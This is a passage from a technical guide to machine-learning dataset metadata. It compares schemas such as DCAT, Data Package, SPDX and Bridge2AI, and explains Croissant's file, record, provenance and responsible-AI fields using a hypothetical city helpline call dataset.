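The page cannot include anything missing from the record, so it omits the eleven days without recordings, the six annotators from the helpline and the promise to delete the calls. It is arguably more misleading than the record. Someone who sees `labelling_team: external` may suspect that the category is crude, but someone who reads "An external team labelled them" will probably assume that the writer would have mentioned any exceptions.

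A page that shows 95 fields in schema order is hard to use, and Pushkarna and colleagues found that different readers need different summaries. The city could use templates to give speech researchers a page that starts with languages and recording conditions, and its lawyers one that starts with the notice and the licence.

Converting a datasheet to a web page can lose information. Bridge2AI warns that its web pages for datasheets compiled by a language model may show incomplete data, and it refers readers to the YAML files. Readers who struggle with YAML are therefore the most likely to miss something. A program could guard against this by checking that every filled field either appears on the page or is on a list of fields the publisher chose to leave out.

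Rendering therefore settles the conflict over format, so a team has little reason to maintain a separate page by hand. The team must still decide what the record should contain. People find the helpline's page useful mainly because of its second paragraph, which someone had to write.

### Schemas for other purposes

Most other schemas cover less than a datasheet and are designed for a specific reader. Schema.org is a vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines. DCAT, from the web standards body W3C, is for data catalogues that exchange entries. It separates a dataset from its distributions, the forms in which people can get it, so a table available as both a CSV file and a spreadsheet would be one dataset with two distributions. W3C adopted DCAT 3 in August 2024.

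DCAT makes no field compulsory, but communities add their own rules in "application profiles". The European profile, DCAT-AP, requires a title and a description for each dataset. MLDCAT-AP extends DCAT-AP to machine learning, with terms for both models and data. The European Commission's interoperability programme developed MLDCAT-AP with OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets and experiments. If the helpline's city is in Europe and has an open data portal, it may need a DCAT-AP entry regardless of any other documentation it writes.

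Data Package v2 is the best fit for `calls.csv`. A valid package needs only one file with a name and a location, but the publisher can also describe each column and set constraints on it. The city could declare that every `call_id` must be unique and that `duration_s` cannot be negative, and a validator would check all 12,000 rows against those rules. The schema covers consent and annotators much less thoroughly, which is why Microsoft extended it.

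A new version of a schema is not much use until tools support it. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Announcing Data Package v2 Support in Frictionless R and Python Libraries* (2026) reports that version 5.21.0 of its Python library can read, write and validate Data Package version 2. The announcement came more than two years after the specification. The R package can read, edit and write the new format as of version 2.0.1, released on 29 October 2026. The Python library detects which version a record uses and, when it cannot tell, accepts the syntax of both. This is easier for publishers but could let through a record that mixes the two.

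SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for software bills of materials, which list a product's components. A company that learns of a fault in one component can use these lists to find every product that contains it. The same idea works for data. If the city withdraws the helpline recordings because callers complain, a company that sells call-routing software needs to know which of its models used them.

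CycloneDX has covered datasets since version 1.5, released in 2023. It requires only a type and a name for each component, with optional fields for the people who own and look after the data. SPDX added dataset fields in version 3.0, released in April 2024, including ones for the collection process and known biases. Its field for sensitive personal information accepts "yes", "no" or "noAssertion". This is better than a boolean because a supplier who has not checked does not have to guess.

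The Data and Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote its provenance standards for businesses that acquire data from others. Version 1.0.0, from 2024, groups its fields under source, provenance and use. They include who issued the data, where the data originated, where to find the consent documents and what the licence permits. A purchasing department could reject a delivery that lacks these entries before an engineer opens a file. The standards give less space to how people labelled the data or what the data represent, so a record that satisfies the purchasing department could still leave most of the datasheet questions unanswered for the engineer.

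### What a translation loses

Many teams need more than one of these formats. The city's portal may require DCAT while researchers want a Data Package, and records written separately can easily contradict each other. A program can generate one record from another if someone has mapped the fields of one schema to their equivalents in the other.

Fields in different standards rarely correspond perfectly, so Bridge2AI's *Semantic Exchange Layer* labels a term in another standard as an exact match, a close match, merely related, or broader or narrower in meaning. Programmers can use these labels to see where a conversion may lose information, but the labels don't prevent the loss.

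Suppose the city corrects its licence statement to read "CC BY 4.0, except for the hold music, which belongs to a music publisher". Bridge2AI's *Class* page for licences and terms of use defines `license_terms` as free text, so the field can hold the whole statement. The table shows how two other schemas handle the same statement.

| Schema | Field | What a converter can store | What happens to the exception |
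|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge2AI | `license_terms` | The full sentence | It stays with the licence |
| DCAT | `dcterms:license` and `dcterms:rights` | A link to CC BY 4.0 in the first field and a statement about the music in the second | It survives if the converter splits the sentence correctly and readers look at both fields |
| Data Package v2 | `licenses` | The identifier `CC-BY-4.0`, with an optional title and link | It has no field of its own and disappears unless someone adds it to the description |

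Each of these records can pass a schema check, but someone who has only the Data Package would conclude that the licence covers the hold music too. Converting it back to Bridge2AI's format would not recover the exception. Bridge2AI marks both DCAT fields as broader than its own, which is a fair warning that translation can lose detail. Its page on licences also has a field for a person who answers licensing questions. The nearest schema.org term is broader, so after translation that person may receive questions unrelated to licensing, such as ones about broken links.

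The city can avoid the main problem by changing the files instead of the metadata. Data Package allows a separate licence for each file, so the city could move the recordings with hold music into a second archive and describe that archive's terms separately. It could also cut the music from the recordings.

Translation can also erase distinctions between kinds of resource. Bridge2AI has separate classes for a dataset, a collection of datasets and a "file collection", which is a group of files within a dataset. All three correspond to the schema.org type "Dataset", so a search engine that receives the translated records cannot distinguish them by type.

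Two fields that match exactly in meaning may still need some work to convert. Bridge2AI lists its collection period as an exact match for a field in Croissant, but Bridge2AI's version has two dates and a text field. Because the structures differ, whoever writes the converter has to decide where to put the text about the eleven missing days.

Bridge2AI runs automatic tests on its mapping files. According to its description, these check that the expected columns are present, that software can parse the files, and that two versions of the mappings agree. The tests cover syntax, schema and cross-references, but people who know both standards still have to judge whether two terms mean the same thing.

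A team that needs several formats should keep the most detailed record as the original and generate the rest from it, without editing the copies. Repeating important exceptions in the general description also helps. Every format discussed here has a field for that description, so a warning about the hold music is more likely to be kept there than in a specialised field.

### Which schema to choose

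The city could sensibly start small, with a DCAT-AP entry for the portal, a Data Package for `calls.csv` and a written datasheet that both records link to. A research group that publishes datasets regularly has more reason to adopt Bridge2AI's core, because it can reuse the templates and converters.

| Main need | Schema | Minimum content | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appear in Google's dataset search | schema.org | Name and description | Google's Rich Results Test |
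| Join a European public catalogue | DCAT-AP, or MLDCAT-AP if the catalogue also lists models | Title and description | Published rule files for linked data |
| Check the contents of tables | Data Package v2 | One file with a name and a location | The Frictionless Python library, which tests the record and the rows |
| Add datasheet topics through a web form | Open Datasheets | Basic facts, plus as much on privacy, security, procedures and use as the publisher knows | Data Package tools for the basic facts, and a person for the rest |
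| Link columns to labelling teams and possible harms | DescribeML | The author decides which details matter | The editor, for syntax and cross-references |
| Publish detailed research datasheets and convert them | Bridge2AI core | A selection from about 95 fields | LinkML's validator |
| Trace datasets through software products | SPDX 3 or CycloneDX | For CycloneDX, a type and a name; SPDX asks for more | Official schema files for each format |
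| Decide whether to accept another company's data | Data and Trust Alliance standards | Source, provenance and permitted use | Mainly the receiving company's staff |
| Load data directly into training code | Croissant | Basic facts, plus descriptions of files and columns | A validator that can also try to load the data |

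## Describing files and records in Croissant

A researcher who downloads the helpline dataset gets an archive and a table. Before training a model, they have to write code that unpacks the archive, finds the recordings and matches each one to its row, and every other user has to write much the same code. Croissant puts instructions for these steps in the metadata record so that a general-purpose library can load the data. MLCommons released version 1.0 in March 2024 and version 1.1 on 29 January 2026.

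### How a record is organised

Croissant uses JSON-LD (JSON for Linked Data), which is ordinary JSON with a few special properties that start with `@`. The `@context` property links short names to published vocabularies, so that, for example, `name` has its schema.org meaning and terms starting with `cr:` belong to Croissant. `@type` gives the kind of thing an entry describes, and `@id` identifies the entry. Because the basic terms come from schema.org, a search engine can read a dataset's name and licence without supporting Croissant, as long as the publisher embeds the record in the dataset's web page.

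*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) divides the format into four layers, which describe the dataset in general, its files, the structure of the records in those files, and the meaning of the records for machine learning. MLCommons requires ten properties.

| Required property | Value for the helpline |
|---|---|
| `@context` | The vocabularies that the record uses |
| `@type` | `sc:Dataset`, the schema.org type for datasets |
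| `dct:conformsTo` | The address of the Croissant 1.1 specification |
| `name` | "City helpline calls" |
| `description` | A summary, with a warning that the licence does not cover the hold music |
| `license` | The address of CC BY 4.0 |
| `url` | The address of the dataset's web page |
| `creator` | The city, as an organisation |
| `datePublished` | 2025-09-15 |
| `distribution` | The list of files |

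The city can add optional properties for provenance, permitted uses and RAI topics. Once the required properties are present, a validator can run schema checks, such as whether the publication date is a valid date. The validator needs `dct:conformsTo` to identify the Croissant version, because the rules differ between versions. For example, version 1.0 uses `repeated` to mark a column that holds lists, while version 1.1 uses `isArray`.

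People can easily forget a required property. The introductory example in MLCommons' own specification omits both `creator` and `datePublished`.

### The archive and the recordings

Croissant describes a single file as a `FileObject`. This is the entry for the helpline's archive:

```json
{
  "@type": "cr:FileObject",
  "@id": "audio.tar",
  "contentUrl": "data/audio.tar",
  "contentSize": "46103142400 B",
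  "encodingFormat": "application/x-tar",
  "sha256": "3b7e0c5d91f24a68b0d3e7f1c2a958467d10fa4c8e6b23957c41d0be9f5a6e82"
}
```

A validator can use this entry to test whether the link works, compare the size of the download with `contentSize`, and recompute the checksum. Croissant uses SHA-256 for checksums, which always produces 64 hexadecimal digits, so a strict validator could reject a checksum of the wrong length without downloading anything. It would reject the ones in the specification's introductory example, which have only 32 digits.

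A matching checksum shows that the researcher has the same file that the city described, but the city may have described the wrong file. If someone had packed the original recordings by mistake, without the bleeps over names and addresses, the checksum would still match.

The archive contains 12,000 recordings, and listing them one by one would make the record very long. A `FileSet` describes them with a pattern instead. Suppose the city has sorted the recordings into two folders, `train` and `test`, and named each file after its call:

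```json
{
  "@type": "cr:FileSet",
  "@id": "recordings",
  "containedIn": { "@id": "audio.tar" },
  "encodingFormat": "audio/wav",
  "includes": ["train/*.wav", "test/*.wav"]
}
```

The asterisk stands for any sequence of characters, so the patterns cover every WAV file in the two folders. A program can now unpack the archive, count the matching files and compare the result with the declared total. Version 1.1 lets the city store that total as a number attached to the records, so the program doesn't have to extract "12,000" from the description.

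The `excludes` property removes files from the set. The city could use it to leave out the recordings with hold music. Software that follows the record would then skip them, but the archive would still contain them, so this would not solve the licensing problem.

The `containedIn` line links to another entry by its `@id`. An object with only an `@id` refers to something defined elsewhere, while an object that also has other properties defines something itself. A cross-reference check would therefore catch a wrong identifier in this line, such as `audio.tgz`, before anyone downloaded 46 GB. Identifiers must also be unique within a record.

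### Joining each recording to its row

The table gets its own `FileObject`, with the identifier `calls.csv` and a separate checksum. This entry doesn't describe what is in the table. For that, Croissant uses a `RecordSet`, which describes a group of records with the same structure. Each `Field` in it is one part of those records, such as a column. (A Croissant `Field` therefore describes part of the data, unlike the metadata fields discussed so far.)

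```json
{
  "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
  "@id": "calls",
  "key": { "@id": "calls/call_id" },
  "field": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "calls/call_id",
      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "source": {
        "fileObject": { "@id": "calls.csv" },
        "extract": { "column": "call_id" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The city would describe `language`, `duration_s` and `topic` in the same way. `source` identifies the file that the values come from, and `extract` identifies the column. MLCommons recommends starting each column's identifier with the name of its record set, as in `calls/call_id`, because another table might have a column with the same name.

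A program can now check that `calls.csv` has the declared columns and that their values have the right types. If the city declares `duration_s` as an integer, the value "4 min" fails. Durations recorded in whole minutes would pass, because only the description gives the unit. The program can also check that no two rows share a `call_id`, as the `key` line declares.

A second record set combines the recordings with the table:

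```json
{
  "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
  "@id": "examples",
  "key": { "@id": "examples/call_id" },
  "field": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "examples/call_id",
      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "source": {
        "fileSet": { "@id": "recordings" },
        "extract": { "fileProperty": "filename" },
        "transform": { "regex": "(.*)\\.wav" }
      },
      "references": { "@id": "calls/call_id" }
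    },
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "examples/audio",
      "dataType": "sc:AudioObject",
      "source": {
        "fileSet": { "@id": "recordings" },
        "extract": { "fileProperty": "content" }
      }
    },
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "examples/topic",
      "dataType": ["sc:Text", "cr:Label"],
      "source": { "@id": "calls/topic" }
    }
  ]
}
```

For the file `train/00417.wav`, the `extract` step gets the filename, `00417.wav`. The `transform` step applies a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to keep only `00417`. The `references` line links this value to the row of `calls.csv` with the same `call_id`. The second field loads the sound, and the third takes the topic from the matching row. A researcher who loads `examples` with a Croissant library gets each recording with its topic, without writing code for this dataset.

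Both fields in the join have the type `sc:Text` to preserve leading zeros. If the city declared `call_id` as an integer, software could read `00417` in the table as 417, which matches no file name.

With the join in place, a program can look for recordings and rows that have no match. It cannot verify from the record that `00417.wav` is call 00417, because two files with swapped names would each still have a matching row. A publisher could catch many such mistakes by comparing the actual length of each recording with `duration_s`, but someone has to write that test separately.

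### Splits and labels

Publishers use different names for the training and test portions of a dataset, such as "train" and "training", so Croissant has standard identifiers for them. The city lists its two folder names in a small record set called `splits`, and links "train" to `cr:TrainingSplit` and "test" to `cr:TestSplit`. It then adds one more field to `examples`:

```json
{
  "@type": "cr:Field",
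  "@id": "examples/split",
  "dataType": "sc:Text",
  "source": {
    "fileSet": { "@id": "recordings" },
    "extract": { "fileProperty": "fullpath" },
    "transform": { "regex": ".*(train|test)/.*" }
  },
  "references": { "@id": "splits/name" }
}
```

This field takes the folder name from each file's path. A program can count the recordings in each split and compare the totals with the declared 10,000 and 2,000. It cannot check whether the same person appears in both splits, because the table does not identify callers. Such overlap could make the test unfair, because a model might do well on the test calls partly because it was trained on some of the same voices.

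Splits can also save download time if each has its own archive. MLCommons gives the example of COCO, an image dataset stored this way, where software can download only the validation images. The helpline dataset has a single archive, so anyone who wants the 2,000 test calls has to download all 12,000 calls. The city could fix this by putting the test calls in their own archive.

In the `examples` record set, the type `cr:Label` marks `topic` as a label, so software can identify it as the field a model should learn to predict. MLCommons describes these machine learning features as experimental and may change them.

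### Version numbers and checksums

Croissant recommends semantic versioning, a system from software development in which a version number has three parts. MLCommons (2024) explains in the 1.0 specification when a publisher should raise each part. For the helpline, it would work like this:

| Change to version 1.0.0 | New version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The city packs the same recordings in a ZIP archive | 1.0.1 | The data are the same in a different package |
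| The city adds a column with the time of day | 1.1.0 | The existing data are unchanged, and there are more of them |
| The city corrects the topic of one call | 2.0.0 | Some of the existing data have changed |

Changing even one label moves the dataset from version 1.0.0 to 2.0.0, because two researchers who test a model on different labels may get different results. They can tell from the version number that this might happen, but not how much has changed, so the city should also keep a log.

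Software can use a checksum to detect that a file has changed, but only the city can say whether the change matters, and it uses the version number to do so. For example, repacking the recordings changes the archive's checksum even though the calls are the same. If the city edits `calls.csv` but forgets to update the record, the file no longer matches its recorded checksum, and software can report the mismatch. MLCommons strongly recommends checksums for all files in a versioned dataset but does not require them.

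Checksums will also be useful when the city deletes the recordings after two years, as it promised callers. A company could search its servers for files with the old checksum and remove them, although this would miss any copies it had unpacked or converted.

### Datasets that keep changing

Some datasets grow continuously, and a checksum for a file that changes every day will soon be wrong. Croissant calls these live datasets and marks them with the property `isLiveDataset`. MLCommons gives stock prices as an example.

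Suppose a publisher has one file of stock prices for each year since 2000 and, during 2023, adds new prices to `stock_data_2023.csv` every day. The files for 2000 to 2022 are finished and can have checksums. The 2023 file should not have one until 2024, because software that compared today's file with yesterday's checksum would report an error.

Similarly, adding today's prices does not change the version number, because users expect the current year to be incomplete, but correcting a price from 2015 does, because researchers may already have relied on the old figure.

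As a result, no one can use the record to verify the newest file, which may well be the one people want most. The version number doesn't help either, since two researchers with version 1.0.0 can hold different data. MLCommons expects software to handle this by filtering the data by date, so a researcher would have to report the last day of data they used.

Putting new data in a new file avoids much of the problem. In the specification's second example, the publisher writes a new file at the end of each day and never adds to it, so every file can have a checksum even though the dataset is still live. If the city published new helpline calls every month, it should create a new archive each time instead of adding to `audio.tar`.

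`isLiveDataset` applies to the whole dataset, not to individual files, so a validator cannot determine whether a file lacks a checksum because it is still changing or because the publisher forgot to add one.

### How people rated the format

Akhtar and colleagues began a user study of Croissant in April 2024 that took about five weeks. They recruited nine volunteers to describe ten popular datasets of text, images, sound or a mixture. Three volunteers described each dataset, which produced 30 descriptions. For each description, the volunteer filled in 16 attributes in a JSON template, using the dataset, its paper and its Hugging Face page. The volunteers then rated the format on scales from 1 to 5.

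| Quality | What the volunteers rated | Result for the 30 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Whether Croissant could capture all the important information | Favourable for 25 |
| Concise | Whether any attributes were redundant or impossible to fill in | None or few for about 60%, and some for seven descriptions |
| Readable | Whether the attribute names were intuitive | Favourable for about 83% |
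| Understandable | Whether the specification was easy to understand | Favourable for about 90% |

The complaints about conciseness mostly concerned RAI attributes, such as annotators' demographics, because this information was missing from the datasets' documentation or hard to find there. Volunteers also confused `creator` with `publisher`, a field that caused much disagreement among Arda and colleagues' annotators.

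The researchers also used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short word sequences that two texts share, to measure the similarity of the three answers to each question. The core attributes averaged 0.55 and the RAI attributes 0.41. The licence had the highest average, 0.74, and the publisher the lowest, 0.26. The researchers acknowledge that BLEU is a poor measure of agreement, because two people can give the same correct answer in different words. The descriptions of FLORES, a translation dataset, scored only 0.03 but may all be correct.

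The ratings are encouraging but don't show that Croissant is easy for most people. All nine volunteers came from the community that develops the format. Some rated it several times, including one who described six datasets, so the 30 ratings are not independent. "Readable" referred only to attribute names, and Akhtar and colleagues note that users may find it hard to write the records by hand.

More importantly, the study did not test the hardest parts of the helpline's record. The 16 attributes covered general facts and RAI topics, and the volunteers did not have to write a `FileSet`, a regular expression or a join. Some evidence suggests that ordinary authors struggle. Arda and colleagues cite a survey of authors in the NeurIPS 2025 datasets track, in which 16% reported difficulties with their submission, mainly because of hosting limits and trouble generating Croissant metadata.

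### Where people use it

The large platforms Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML adopted Croissant at its launch, as Benjelloun and Mattson announced, and Google's Dataset Search let people search for datasets that use it. By the time Akhtar and colleagues wrote their paper, the three platforms described more than 400,000 datasets in the format. The total has since reached about 700,000, and the adopters MLCommons lists include Dataverse, which many universities use to publish data, and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

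CKAN, a widely used system for running open-data portals, has added Croissant to its existing DCAT extension, so administrators don't have to install a separate one. If the helpline's city uses CKAN, its portal could offer a Croissant record alongside the DCAT entry.

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach beyond datasets by proposing a related metadata format to make evaluations of machine learning models reproducible.

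Most datasets that have Croissant records have them because a few platforms generate the records automatically. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, and most publishers there have probably never written any Croissant themselves. The automatic records vary in how much they contain.

Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, uploaded seven datasets, most of them medical, to Hugging Face and Kaggle and examined the resulting records. Hugging Face's records had no record sets for five of the seven datasets, and Kaggle's had none for three. The researchers were promoting their own tool for generating records, and they chose difficult datasets, so these failures are probably more common in their sample than on the platforms as a whole. They still show that a dataset can count towards the 700,000 without being loadable from its record. Croissant's required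 properties include `distribution` but not a description of what the files contain.

### Large datasets and unusual files

Some of the datasets in that comparison were difficult because one record was spread over several files. In a collection of 71 heart recordings, each recording has a header file with the sampling rate, a signal file and an annotation file, so a program that doesn't know the format treats the collection as 213 separate items. Satellite images were difficult because they had 12 bands of light, while ordinary image software is designed for three colours.

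Croissant itself can describe both collections, and Al Attrach and colleagues generated valid records for them with software that can read the formats. The publisher needs either such software or enough knowledge to write the record by hand.

Croissant has more difficulty with HDF5 and Zarr, which store large scientific measurements, such as climate data, as arrays inside a complex file. In version 1.1, a publisher can state an array's shape, but the listed extraction methods cover whole files, lines, columns and JSON, not arrays inside an HDF5 file. Akhtar and colleagues left these formats to a later extension for geographical data. Until tools support them, a publisher can list an HDF5 file and give its checksum, but users need their own code to read it.

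For very large datasets, keeping the record short makes checks less precise. The helpline's `FileSet` covers 12,000 recordings in a few lines, but the only checksum is for the whole archive. If one recording is damaged, a validator can detect that something is wrong but can't identify which file to replace. The city could instead list every recording as a `FileObject` with its own checksum. This would work for the helpline, but a dataset with a billion images would need a billion entries. A practical compromise is to divide the data into archives of moderate size and give each a checksum, so that users only have to download the damaged archive again.

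## Recording origin, terms of use and known limits

A researcher can use the record described so far to load the helpline calls without learning that the city covered names with bleeps, removed the calls of people who objected, or promised to delete the recordings after two years. Croissant's RAI fields can hold these facts, mostly as prose. Version 1.1 also supports two W3C standards, PROV-O and ODRL, which express a dataset's origin and terms of use in a form software can process.

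### Where the RAI fields come from

In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) designed the fields after comparing eight existing ways of describing data, including DescribeML and the dataset pages on Hugging Face and Kaggle, to find topics that core Croissant lacked. Hugging Face's documentation inspired the fields on limitations, biases and social impact, and Kaggle's inspired some of the fields on collection. The group worked in two-week cycles, listed questions that should be answerable from the fields, and tried out drafts on sample datasets. They designed the fields for five purposes: following a dataset through its life, judging its labels, understanding data that a community produced, assessing safety and fairness, and complying with regulations.

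MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) lists 20 fields. All of them hold text except `rai:dataCollectionTimeframe`, which holds dates. For `rai:dataCollectionType`, MLCommons recommends 16 values, such as "Surveys" and "Web Scraping", but a validator has to accept any other text. In one of the specification's examples, for a set of satellite images, this field contains a sentence about the number and size of the images.

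Numbers are often written in prose as well. In the example for DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, `rai:annotationsPerItem` contains a full sentence, and a program would have to extract the number 104 from it. Another field describes the raters as "57 women and 47 men" in the same string as their ages and ethnicities. A researcher who wants to filter for datasets with a balanced group of annotators would need software that interprets such sentences. FAIR², a project that also uses the RAI fields, enters just "3" for the annotations per item. A program can read that easily, but software that uses this field has to handle both kinds of answer.

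Text fields also accept text about the wrong dataset. Another example in the specification describes ROOTS, a multilingual text collection used to train the language model BLOOM. Its entry for biases repeats the DICES entry's wording about safety ratings of conversations and the age groups of raters, apparently copied by mistake. A reader who knows ROOTS would notice the error at once, but the entry passes any check for non-empty text.

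Typed fields don't prevent such mistakes either. In the example for The Stack, a collection of computer code, the prose gives June 2022 as the end of the downloads, but the date field gives 31 December 2022. The field's name, `rai:dataCollectionTimeFrameEnd`, is also not on MLCommons' list. JSON-LD lets publishers use any property name, so a program that looks for the official field would find nothing and might not report an error. FAIR² has the same problem with `rai:useCases`, which should be `rai:dataUseCases`.

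Text works well for describing biases and limitations, but an integer would suit the number of labels per item better, since it would be easier to search and check and would lose very little information.

Provenance and conditions of use have since moved into Croissant's main specification, according to MLCommons' *Updated introduction of Responsible AI in the 1.1 spec*. The RAI extension remains as a machine-readable format for data cards and a place to try out new ideas.

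### The eight entries that NeurIPS requires

Few publishers would fill in 20 fields by choice. For its 2026 datasets track, NeurIPS worked with the Croissant RAI team on a shorter list of eight entries that every submission with a new dataset must include. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced the requirement in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* on 4 May, two days before papers were due. Authors who first heard of it then could only describe what they had already done, so the entries could not prompt the early reflection that Gebru and colleagues want.

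Five of the entries are text fields from the 2024 specification. `rai:hasSyntheticData` is not in that specification, and the last two entries use PROV-O. The preferred hosting platforms generate only the core of a Croissant file, so authors have to add all eight entries themselves.

The table gives a weak and a strong answer for the helpline. The last column shows the highest level at which software could test at least part of the strong answer.

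| Entry | Value type | Weak answer | Strong answer | Highest level for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations, `rai:dataLimitations` | Text | "The data may not generalise." | "We recorded no calls after June, so questions about school places, which peak in September, are rare. 310 calls have no topic. Do not use the data to identify callers." | File: count the rows without a topic |
| Biases, `rai:dataBiases` | Text | "There may be demographic bias." | "We removed the calls of people who objected to our notice, but it played only in the main language. People who did not understand it could not object, so we probably kept more of their calls. 960 calls are in other languages." | File: count the calls in each language |
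| Personal or sensitive information, `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | Text | "We removed personal data." | "Bleeps cover names and addresses, but voices can still identify people. Many callers mention health or debt. We checked 200 calls and found two names without a bleep." | File: transcribe the calls and search for names |
| Use cases, `rai:dataUseCases` | Text | "Training and testing." | "The topics show which department should take a call. Two people labelled the same 500 calls separately and agreed on 430. We have not tested whether the data can help to detect distress." | File: recalculate the agreement, if the city publishes both sets of labels |
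| Social impact, `rai:dataSocialImpact` | Text | "The data will improve public services." | "Callers may reach the right department sooner. A model may misdirect second-language callers more often, so we ask users to test each language separately. Someone could imitate a caller's voice." | Schema: confirm that there is some text |
| Synthetic data, `rai:hasSyntheticData` | True or false | "False", because the callers are real | "True", with a note under provenance activities that a computer-generated voice reads out the phone menu | Cross-reference: look for an activity that mentions the voice |
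| Source datasets, `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | One or more web addresses | "City archive" | The address of a catalogue page for the unedited recordings, which gives their publisher and terms | Outside: open the page and compare the terms |
| Provenance activities, `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | Structured entries with descriptions and agents | "We recorded and labelled calls." | Separate entries for recording, bleeping and labelling, with dates. They mention the eleven days without recordings, the 34 agency workers and the six helpline staff | Cross-reference: check that the dates are in a possible order |

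In most rows, the strong answer is more useful to a reader and easier to check because it makes a specific claim. A program can count the calls without a topic, whereas nobody can test "the data may not generalise". NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for the eight entries, similarly advises authors to describe the actual demographic distribution rather than mention possible bias. They might state, for example, that most annotators came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and had been through higher education.

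A program can confirm only part of each answer. It can count 960 calls in other languages, but it can't determine whether the city kept too many of them, because nobody knows how many second-language callers would have objected if they had understood the notice.

The entry on personal information is unusual because NeurIPS asks authors to state explicitly when a dataset contains none. A scan of the files can show that such a statement is false. A scan that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the statement is true, since software might miss details that could together identify a caller, such as a rare illness and the street where the bakery burned down.

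MLCommons and NeurIPS give the use-cases field, `rai:dataUseCases`, different meanings. MLCommons defines it mainly as a list of activities such as training, testing and fine-tuning, so "Training and testing" is an acceptable answer. NeurIPS uses it to ask what real-world concept the data measure and what evidence shows that they measure it reliably. Software that compares records from both sources wouldn't detect the difference, because the field name and type are the same.

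The boolean for synthetic data gives the helpline recordings, which contain a synthetic menu voice, the same value as a dataset written entirely by a language model. NeurIPS therefore strongly encourages authors who answer "true" to name the generator and explain how they checked its output. A search for datasets without synthetic content would still exclude the helpline recordings, although a speech researcher could easily cut out the menu.

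The form has spaces for up to five source datasets and five activities. Authors must give a web address for each source and can add its name, publisher and licence. For crowdwork, NeurIPS asks which platform the authors used, how they selected workers and how much they paid them.

Authors can point to a section of their paper if Croissant cannot express something, such as an equation. "See Appendix C" counts as an answer, but it doesn't help someone searching thousands of records, and it may not help a reader in ten years if the paper and the data have been separated.

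### Describing where data came from with PROV-O

W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) is a vocabulary for describing provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is something like a file or a dataset. Dublin Core, which maintains metadata standards, defines an activity as something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity or an entity.

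Links connect them. The helpline's `audio.tar` is an entity that comes from another entity, the unedited recordings. The bleeping is an activity, and the helpline team is an agent. The city can add this to the archive's existing entry:

```json
{
  "@type": "cr:FileObject",
  "@id": "audio.tar",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "unedited-recordings" },
  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
    "@type": "prov:Activity",
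    "prov:label": "Covering names and addresses with bleeps",
    "prov:startedAtTime": "2025-07-07T09:00:00Z",
    "prov:endedAtTime": "2025-08-22T17:00:00Z"
  },
  "prov:wasAttributedTo": {
    "@type": "prov:Agent",
    "prov:label": "City helpline team"
  }
}
```

The published record should use the full web address of the recordings' catalogue page instead of `unedited-recordings`. MLCommons gives the example of ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet image collection with deliberately damaged pictures, and identifies its source only as `urn:dataset:ImageNet`. A program can recognise that name in another record but can't open it like a web page.

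Suppose a university transcribes the helpline calls and a company translates the transcripts. If both publish records with `prov:wasDerivedFrom`, a program can trace the translations back to the city's recordings and compare the licences at each step. If the transcripts were for non-commercial use only, the program could warn the company before the company sold the translations. It can also detect impossible histories, such as transcripts finished before the calls were recorded.

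Tracing from a source to the datasets made from it is harder. When the city deletes the recordings, it will want to find everyone who made something from them, but its record doesn't link to the transcripts or translations. It needs a search index of other publishers' records, and even that will miss anyone who didn't publish a record.

Croissant can also record provenance for a single column or even a single value. If `calls.csv` had a column that identified the annotator of each topic, the record could link every label to the person who chose it. A researcher could then compare the agency workers' labels with those of the helpline staff, which was impossible with the `labelling_team: external` field. MLCommons' example includes each annotator's gender and age. Only six annotators came from the helpline, so their colleagues could probably identify them from these details. The city should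 therefore publish only whether each annotator came from the agency or the helpline.

MLCommons says that provenance in Croissant 1.1 enables "complete data lineage" and chain-of-custody checks, but a Croissant record gives weaker assurance than a chain of custody. Each person who receives a piece of police evidence signs for it, whereas a single publisher can write a dataset's whole Croissant history afterwards, and nobody else has to confirm it. If a publisher mixed television subtitles into a dataset of transcripts and left them out of the record, a program would follow the remaining links without finding a gap.

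Other people can sometimes check a dataset's documented history against the data. Anyone can listen to a sample of the calls and compare them with the university's transcripts, but only the city can repeat the bleeping, because it alone has the unedited recordings.

### Writing terms of use with ODRL

Programs must be able to read what people may do with a dataset as well as where it came from. Croissant's tags for permitted use can come from the Data Use Ontology (DUO), which is common in health research. The tag `DUO_0000042`, for example, means "General Research Use". For rules with several parts, MLCommons recommends the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). ODRL began in 2001 as a way to state rights over digital content and, according to Dublin Core, became a W3C standard in February 2018.

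In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, a policy is a group of rules, and each rule concerns an action on an asset, such as a dataset. A permission allows the action, a prohibition forbids it, and a duty requires it. A constraint adds a condition, such as a date.

The helpline's licence causes a problem here. A separate rule against identifying callers would contradict CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with credit. A program that read only the licence would accept a use that the policy forbids. Suppose the city notices this before publication, keeps CC BY 4.0 for `calls.csv` and writes its own terms for the recordings. It permits research, forbids identifying callers by voice, and requires users to delete their copies before 2027, when the oldest calls turn two:

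```json
"usageInfo": {
  "@type": ["CreativeWork", "odrl:Offer"],
  "odrl:assigner": { "@id": "city" },
  "odrl:target": { "@id": "audio.tar" },
  "odrl:permission": {
    "@type": "odrl:Permission",
    "odrl:action": {
      "@id": "duo:0000042",
      "name": "General Research Use"
    }
  },
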